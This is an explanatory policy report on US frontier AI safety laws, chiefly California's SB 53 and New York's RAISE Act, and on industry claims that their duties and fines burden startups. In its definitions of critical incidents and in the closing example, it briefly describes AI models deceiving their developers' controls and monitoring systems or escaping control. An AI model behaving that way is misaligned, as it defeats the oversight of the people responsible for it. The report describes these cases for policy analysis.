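# Industry lobbying against AI safety bills and the claim that fines threaten small AI companies

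## The safety disclosure bills and the companies they name

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have written laws for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Trade groups and venture investors have lobbied against these bills, and one of their main arguments is that the paperwork and fines would burden small companies the most. Most of these laws are safety disclosure laws, which require developers to report serious incidents to the state and publish how they manage severe risks, but do not prescribe how to build the model.

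Whether a small company could be fined under a bill depends first on which companies the bill covers. Each bill defines them by some combination of computing power, training cost and revenue, and the combination has changed from bill to bill.

### What the laws require

New York later adopted most of the wording of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act's first test is the computing power used to train a model, measured roughly by the number of arithmetic operations. The statute, archived in AGORA's legislation collection as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A company that has trained one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

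Under the second test, a frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a technology giant therefore counts as large. The total excludes the revenue of investors who hold minority stakes without control.

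Large frontier developers have the heaviest duty, which is to write and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company.

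Developers, rather than the state, decide what goes in the framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they need only describe whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage these risks. But they must also comply with what they write, which makes any voluntary promise in the framework a legal duty. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons.

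The transparency report is a shorter document, due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer owes the basic version, which gives:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date, the languages and the types of output;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A developer meets this requirement if it already publishes these facts in a model card, the technical description usually published with a release. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months by default.

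Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit.

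SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

In both California and New York, the attorney general enforces the law by suing for a civil penalty, a fine that involves no criminal conviction. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in each state, and the actual amount depends on severity. Much of the dispute is about what opponents call technical violations, such as late or incomplete filings that harmed nobody. Many state privacy laws have given companies a right to cure in such cases, a period in which they may correct a violation before the state can penalise them.

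### From SB 1047 to the federal drafts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's first attempt, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some versions that had been fine-tuned (trained further) at high cost. The bill went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to have a yearly outside audit, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that such laws burden small companies.

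Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the signing as a boost to innovation as well as to safety. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

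In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to BillTrack50's bill log (2025).

The version that passed in June had no revenue test. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, or if its maker produced it from such a model by knowledge distillation, at a computing cost above $5 million. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one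 to give it similar abilities. Like SB 1047, this text barred a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Hochul signed the act with an agreement that the legislature would later pass changes it had settled with her, a New York practice known as chapter amendments. The amending act became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). It replaced the original article with a text close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* highlights the new $500 million revenue threshold, lower maximum penalties and a later start date of 1 January 2027. The amending act also removed the ban on risky deployment and the separate treatment of distilled models.

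The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it has. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. They also split the office's running costs among themselves. Unlike California's law, the act exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York, and it has no whistleblower clause.

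Illinois followed when Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill covering safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection earlier in 2026, but he plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Congress has worked on drafts that would impose similar duties nationally and preempt, or override, some state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It used California's category of large frontier developers and its frontier AI framework, but added an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion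 Draft* (2026). For three years, the draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build models, while still letting them regulate how people use those models.

The two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Its requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, tiered by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline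 on 19 November that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

At the start of December 2026, there was no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the state laws stood. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what shape the party's AI policy will take.

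The European Union acted earlier and set lower thresholds. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a copyright policy. Most must also keep technical documentation, with some relief for open-source models. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, the law presumes that it carries systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

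| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Coverage threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute; fine-tuned versions above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports, whistleblower protection, no release at unreasonable risk |
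| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developer: above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: also frontier AI framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Replaced by the March 2026 amendment | At least one frontier model (above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million) and over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Safety protocol, test records, incident reports within 72 hours, no deployment at unreasonable risk |
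| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Effective 1 January 2027 | Same two thresholds as SB 53 | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also framework, risk summaries and disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Developers of frontier AI | Frontier safety duties |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split into 11 bills | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, risk disclosure before release, audit every six months |
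| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | Not enacted; preemption clause under revision | Models above 10^26 operations, with tiers by developer size | Model cards, framework, incident reports, independent audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | All general-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | All: training summary, copyright policy. Systemic risk: also evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports |

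### The opponents

Two of the best-known opponents are investors. Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, and Y Combinator is a San Francisco accelerator that gives young companies money and training in return for shares. The American Innovators Network is an advocacy group that speaks for startups and their investors.

The others are business associations. The Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group that describes itself as centre-left, and TechNet is a national association of technology executives. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents its member technology companies in Washington and in state capitals. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents businesses of all kinds in the state.

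When SB 53 was heard in September 2025, the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not yet have revised their positions in response to amendments printed only the week before.

### Three meanings of "small"

In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, states that neither law is scoped to apply to small developers. But Gluck also notes that "even smaller firms" must publish a transparency report if they meet the definition of a frontier developer. Both statements can be true because "small" refers to very different companies in this debate.

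A six-person startup might sell software that checks leases by sending each one to a model run by OpenAI or Anthropic and returning a formatted answer. Because the startup has not trained a frontier model, it is not a frontier developer under the California or New York act, and neither act requires it to produce a framework, a transparency report or an incident report. Some startups also fine-tune the models they use, and both statutes count fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. But they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and a startup's fine-tuning ordinarily uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

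Accounts of the federal FRONTIER Act differ on companies that only use AI tools built by others. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, these companies would face the lightest requirements. Broadband Breakfast describes a bill that covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, which would leave the lease-checking startup with no duties.

**A well-funded laboratory with little revenue.** Suppose a company has raised $2 billion from investors, employs 150 people and spends $300 million on computing to train a single model above 10^26 operations. Last year it earned $40 million. It is a small company with a frontier-scale model. The RAISE Act as passed would have applied all its duties to this laboratory because it covered companies based on their compute spending. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the laboratory is a frontier developer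 but not a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, it also may not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not have to write a frontier AI framework.

If the laboratory's revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would lose that lighter treatment at the beginning of 2028, when it would become a large frontier developer no matter how few people it employed.

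A mid-sized model maker trains and sells its own general-purpose models but uses much less computing power than the leading laboratories. If its largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would fall outside both state laws, even with $600 million in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the computing test. In the European Union, the same model would exceed the 10^25 threshold, and its maker would face the duties for systemic risk.

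Distillation could have complicated how the RAISE Act, as passed, applied to mid-sized AI companies. A company that spent $6 million on computing to distil someone else's frontier model would have owned what the law defined as a "frontier model", but it would have had no duties until its total spending on such models passed $100 million.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature called for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and each year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of frontier models and the two classes of developer. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. New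 York's new office can write its own rules, including additional reporting requirements.

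## The case made by trade groups and venture investors

Most of the opponents' letters date from 2024 and concern SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Y Combinator wrote one that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a campaign website against the bill, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm also exchanged long letters with the bill's author, Scott Wiener. In 2025 many of the same groups turned to New York's RAISE Act and to SB 53. Their arguments changed less than the bills did, so some of the objections fit SB 1047 much better than the laws California and New York now have.

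### Compliance as a fixed cost

Writing a safety plan takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one. If the plan, the lawyers and the filings cost $500,000 a year, a company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 5% of it on them, while a company with $100 billion would spend 0.0005%. Opponents of the bills conclude that a rule that treats every developer alike shields the largest ones from competition.

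In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups must hire expensive outside counsel (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He added that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that people will have fewer AI products to choose from if only a few large companies can afford to develop models.

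Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, described the burden in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation with Perault published after Newsom signed SB 53. He said a typical AI startup is seven people around a table. In his account, most have doctorates in computer science, none knows any law, and much of their funding goes into computing. He argued that writing an impact report would slow them down substantially and that they would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm to do it. He has heard founders say they will stay out of Europe for now because its rules are too complicated.

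The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote that compliance has "an outsized impact" on small teams. Eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress and CCIA, and one policy expert signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter to New York's legislative leaders. They called the tests and yearly audits in the RAISE Act, as it then stood, barriers to entry for new model developers.

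A law could also hurt startups that have no duties under it. Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents startups in policy debates, pointed out that many of them build on other companies' models and benefit when those companies compete on price and quality. If a law discourages firms from developing models, startups will have fewer suppliers. This argument is harder to answer than the claim that regulators will fine small startups, because raising the coverage threshold does not resolve it. But it holds only if the duties are heavy enough to deter model developers, and Engine offered no evidence that they were.

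Chamber of Progress (2024) similarly complained that an early draft of SB 1047, which treated models derived from existing ones more leniently than new ones, would entrench the companies whose models others already used.

Fines add to the fixed-cost argument because a penalty that a technology giant could easily absorb could put a startup out of business. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. The New York coalition objected that fines tied to computing budgets and headcount punish the resources that research needs. American Innovators Network, a startup group, warned on its campaign page *Stop the RAISE Act* of "major penalties for unclear violations" that could force early-stage companies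 to close.

### Vague standards

The word "unclear" in that warning refers to a separate objection. SB 1047 required safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Ramaswamy complained that the bill's only guidance on "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. CalChamber had raised similar problems in May 2024, in a letter on behalf of itself and nine other associations, including the Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024). They asked what a "reasonable margin for safety" was, and how a developer could report "unsafe behavior" that the bill never defined. On this view, a company acting in good faith would not know whether it had complied until a court ruled.

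The dispute became heated over the bill's requirement that developers certify, under penalty of perjury, what harms a model might cause and how far their precautions might fall short. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quoted Y Combinator's letter as claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this categorically false. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a forecast that merely turned out to be wrong would not qualify.

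Wiener was right about that, and Ramaswamy largely conceded it in his reply before offering a better argument. An officer who must swear to a list of speculative risks has to decide which to include, and will worry about omitting any. Lawyers will advise listing everything, and readers will then learn very little from the list. Ramaswamy cited Joost Impink and colleagues (2021), who found that beyond a certain volume, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This concern remained after the perjury clause was gone, because it applies to any law that relies on companies describing their own risks.

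The RAISE Act as passed used the same "unreasonable risk" standard, which the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, called subjective. An earlier draft required both an independent audit and a separate judgement of reasonableness. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked why a developer that had passed a thorough audit also needed to pass the reasonableness test.

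American law often uses the word "reasonable", which partly answers these objections. Negligence cases depend on whether someone took reasonable care, and Wiener noted that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer for negligence. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between software companies and their users often block such claims, so the bill would still add liability. That is a fair point about customers' claims, but it applies less to strangers injured in a disaster, who have signed no contract with the developer.

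Under SB 1047, whether a company could release its model depended on the uncertain terms. SB 53 dealt with more of the problem by having those terms mostly determine what a company must write down and report.

The drafting also became tighter. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, criticised the August 2025 draft for counting any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident. It gave the example of an employee who gains access through a clerical error and changes nothing. The signed law counts such access only if it results in death or injury. The draft also covered a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack, whereas the signed law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The ban on false or misleading statements exempts those "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances",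 as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it. This exemption is probably the most useful sentence in the act for companies worried about honest mistakes, even though it relies on the word "reasonable", which they had complained about.

The Business Software Alliance asked whether the 15 days for reporting an incident start when a company suspects one, believes it has happened or confirms it. SB 53 still counts from "discovery", which leaves some uncertainty. New York's amended act is clearer, since a reasonable belief is enough to start its 72-hour deadline.

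### Thresholds that startups might reach

When critics said SB 1047 would hurt startups, Wiener usually replied that the bill did not cover them, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy called that figure "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several in his firm's portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. He also read the bill as covering anyone who modified a covered model in any way, including startups that build on open models.

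He also argued that AI models would outgrow a fixed threshold. He cited figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power used to train them was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer whose largest model took 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. Appenzeller later made the same case using chip speeds. He said the leading AI chip managed about 4 trillion operations per second a decade ago and about 4 quadrillion today, so any fixed number in a statute is "just a time bomb".

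Engine doubted that letting regulators adjust the threshold would help. It argued that regulators would have to keep raising the threshold to keep up with advancing technology, and that lowering it because developers can do more with fewer resources would cover more companies.

New York's original bill paired its computing threshold with a $100 million threshold for total training costs, which had no time limit. American Innovators Network argued in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that because costs accumulated over a company's whole life, "every startup will eventually be covered". Appenzeller said some startups had spent that much within their first 12 months, and that anyone building a competitive large language model would reach the threshold, though a company making a music model might not. He also said that two companies that had each spent $55 million would exceed it by merging,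 and that a startup building on someone else's open model may have no way of finding out what the original training cost, and so cannot work out its own total.

Perault and Appenzeller preferred a revenue threshold, because a company with large sales has money for lawyers and a product that people use. But they had a reservation about SB 53's $500 million threshold, because it could put a small firm in the same class as Google. One company with only tens of employees had reached an annual run rate of that size (recent sales projected over a full year) after about 15 months. Perault expected legislators to reply that a company earning that much can afford a general counsel, and he called that fair. Appenzeller said compliance might slow most companies of that size but would no longer put them out of business.

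### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Engine explained that startups value this because someone else has already paid for the expensive training, so they can spend their money on adapting the model to a particular job. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, also warned that the bill would deter small firms from using open models to compete with larger ones.

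These groups had good reason to worry about SB 1047, because it required developers to be able to shut a model down. The AI Alliance objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers have no control over copies that others have downloaded. CalChamber and its co-signatories added that reporting every safety incident would mean monitoring every later use of the model. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), another coalition called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier".

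Wiener replied that he had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. But Ramaswamy read the amended text as exempting only modified versions outside the developer's control, so the original model would still need a shutdown switch wherever it was. He also feared that hackers could exploit the switch.

The RAISE Act as passed had no shutdown duty, but it created a similar problem. The AI Alliance noted that developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including unauthorised use of weights they had already made public. They would also have had to assess the risks of smaller models that other people distilled from theirs.

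Little of this applies to the laws that California and New York eventually enacted. Neither requires a shutdown switch or forbids a release, and the security section of a frontier AI framework concerns unreleased weights. A company that publishes a frontier model must produce the same documents as one that keeps its model private. It may have more trouble detecting incidents, since other people run the model on their own machines, but SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers one.

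Appenzeller still sees harm to open development, saying that American open releases had slowed partly because companies fear lawsuits and that the best open models in some areas now come from China. He gave no evidence that fear of lawsuits contributed to the slowdown. Even if it did, SB 53 creates no new right to sue a developer over what other people do with a published model.

### Fifty sets of rules

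A company that operates nationally might have to learn a different set of definitions, deadlines and forms in every state. Large companies can employ people to do this, but small ones usually can't. Engine wrote that startups find a single national standard clearer and easier to follow. In 2024 CalChamber's coalition and NVCA also wanted California to wait for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was then preparing guidelines for testing large models. After Newsom signed SB 53, differing state rules became the main objection in American Innovators Network's *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). The group warned that startups, which it calls "Little Tech", would face "50-state compliance regimes".

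This worry has not come true so far for frontier models, though it is reasonable about state regulation in general. Three states have enacted frontier safety laws, but New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and the federal draft of June 2026 also borrowed from California. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from adding their own frontier rules. Soon after it was signed, Tran (2025) suggested in *Governing Frontier AI* that the law could serve as a blueprint for a national framework.

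Some differences between the New York and California laws add work for developers. Suppose a developer establishes on a Monday morning that its model has deceived its monitoring systems, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident in both states. It must report the incident to New York by Thursday morning, while California allows 15 days. The developer can send both offices the same report by Thursday, so the mismatch adds a second filing rather than a second compliance programme. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of its office's running costs, and that office can add reporting rules later, which could widen the gap between the states. But the added burden would fall on frontier developers, and a startup that only builds on their models has nothing to file in either state.

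As Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* noted, Congress was deadlocked on comprehensive AI legislation when Newsom signed SB 53, and it still has not passed any. A state that had followed the advice to leave regulation to Congress would have had no rules for frontier models in the meantime.

Opponents also warned that companies would leave. Y Combinator argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would spare developers outside California and so encourage those in the state to move. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their headquarters. Ramaswamy found no such condition in the text, and thought courts would presume that the law stopped at the state's borders. In New York, the coalition made the opposite complaint, that the RAISE Act would reach developers across the country and make the state a de facto national regulator. The two complaints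 came from different groups about different bills, but they are in tension, because a company gains nothing by moving if the law applies wherever it sells.

The evidence on relocation is limited. Ramaswamy pointed out that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. The Office of the Governor of California reported that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI and machine learning startups in 2024. Both figures predate any frontier AI law, so they indicate how attractive the region already was but can't measure the effect of such a law.

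### Punishing misuse instead of regulating development

Most of the opponents think legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, which would make all of these objections matter less. Perault compared AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who injures a person with a hammer, but nobody writes special rules for making hammers. He made the same argument about computing, where Congress never regulated the basic protocols of the internet but online fraud is still illegal. Most harmful conduct is already illegal whatever tool the offender uses, so he would rather give prosecutors the training and staff to enforce existing law.

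Others added that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. The Business Software Alliance observed that the same model might help run critical infrastructure or write a recipe. CalChamber's coalition wrote that small models can pose greater risks than large ones, and Appenzeller made the same point about small models trained for a single specialised task. Rinehart thought the real obstacle to building a chemical or biological weapon is getting the materials. Ramaswamy, Perault and their colleague Martin Casado argued in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that legislators should focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do.

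The hammer comparison works well for fraud or harassment, where the police can find an offender and a court can compensate the victim, but less well for the harms these laws define as catastrophic. Someone who releases a pathogen may be dead or out of reach by the time a prosecutor acts, and no court can compensate for 50 deaths. If a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no misuser to punish.

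The law also places duties on some manufacturers before anyone gets hurt. Drug companies, for example, must test their products before selling them. American carmakers must report safety defects to a federal regulator, which is closer to what SB 53 requires of AI developers than the New York coalition's analogy for the RAISE Act, blaming a carmaker for every accident. A law that dealt only with misuse would also leave the public without information that only the developer has, such as its test results and what went wrong inside the company before release.

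The opponents have a stronger argument about size. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss a small model that is unusually good at something harmful. But if small models can be just as dangerous, the obvious remedy is to extend the duties to some smaller developers, which these groups say they want to prevent.

Laws about the use of AI may be no easier on small companies. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom to veto five bills, including SB 53. It said AB 1018, on high-risk uses of AI, would threaten small enterprises and even firms outside technology. It also said SB 7, on employers' automated decisions, could burden small businesses that use AI software to schedule shifts. Its objections to SB 53 did not mention small companies. They concerned third-party audits, the timing and scope of transparency reports, a vague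 definition of catastrophic risk and the patchwork of state laws.

### From liability to disclosure

The 2024 letters opposed SB 1047, which gave critics much to object to. Besides requiring certification under penalty of perjury and a shutdown switch, the bill would have let the attorney general seek the deletion of a model. Ramaswamy pointed out that a startup with no duties under the bill could lose its product overnight if the model it was built on were deleted. This was one of his strongest points about small businesses, but it doesn't apply to SB 53, which has no such provision.

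The Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association both opposed the August 2025 draft, partly because it required third-party audits from 2030 in a field with no agreed auditing standards. The signed law dropped this requirement. The final amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal risks from the public documents, so developers send confidential summaries to the state instead. An analysis from the California Legislature described the result as "an extremely light-touch approach".

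Some opponents of California's SB 53 softened their tone. The American Innovators Network said it shared the aim of greater transparency. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, praised "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups", according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). But he objected that the law regulated how companies develop the technology, which he said could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest firms. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, but Anthropic supported it and Meta called the law "a positive step".

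McCune's complaint describes SB 1047 more accurately than SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer in California may train and release any model, as long as it makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework. Compliance still takes staff and legal advice, so the fixed-cost argument still applies, as do the arguments about thresholds and separate state laws. McCune proposed a federal standard, and he said that recent conversations with the House and Senate about one had been encouraging.

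## The case made by sponsors and supporters of the bills

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes and campaigns for it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. SB 53's sponsors were Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI policy, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues. Some researchers and startup founders supported the bill, as did Anthropic, one of the developers it would regulate.

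Supporters answer the fixed-cost argument by saying that most of the duties fall on a few very large companies, which were doing much of the work before any law required it.

### Duties that developers had already accepted

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to test their models and set up safety protocols. SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Encode (2025) made a similar point in a letter of support, noting that the large developers themselves warn that their systems could pose serious risks.

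When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said it already published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and reduces risk as its models improve, and a detailed system card for each model. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. Anthropic would have to pay for compliance itself, so its view that the duties were manageable is some evidence that they are, though only for a company of its size.

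In thezvi's *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the RAISE Act as passed and reached the same conclusion. He wrote that most of the affected laboratories already published safety protocols and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. An incident report needed a date, a reason the event qualified and a short plain description, which he thought a company could write in two sentences. He put the burden at a tiny fraction of these companies' costs but gave no figure.

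This argument is stronger for SB 53's publishing duties than for its other requirements, because no company was already reporting incidents to California under a statutory deadline. Making a promise also costs more once a state can penalise a company for breaking it, because lawyers will want to check every sentence.

### Promises that competition can undo

Companies may already do most of this, but Anthropic argued that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A laboratory that delays a model for three months to improve its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a law that gave both the same duty would remove the rival's advantage.

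Less than six months later, for example, Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

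SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a large frontier developer weaken its framework as long as it discloses the change. The state can penalise the developer for breaking a promise in the framework, but cannot stop it from removing the promise. The law therefore does much more to keep developers transparent under competitive pressure than to keep them cautious.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for stronger rules. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he wrote that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also said companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

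### Risks that only the developer can see

Customers and the government know only what a developer tells them about how its model behaved in testing, which safeguards failed and what its staff are doing with unreleased models. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said in a press release from Encode that SB 53 would let outsiders see the largest developers' safety practices. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that sandwich shops faced more legal requirements than these companies.

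Wiener's office gave the example of a developer that adds controls to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, then finds during routine testing that the model produces deceptive output about how well those controls work. No one has been hurt, and people outside the company could not know about the deception. SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

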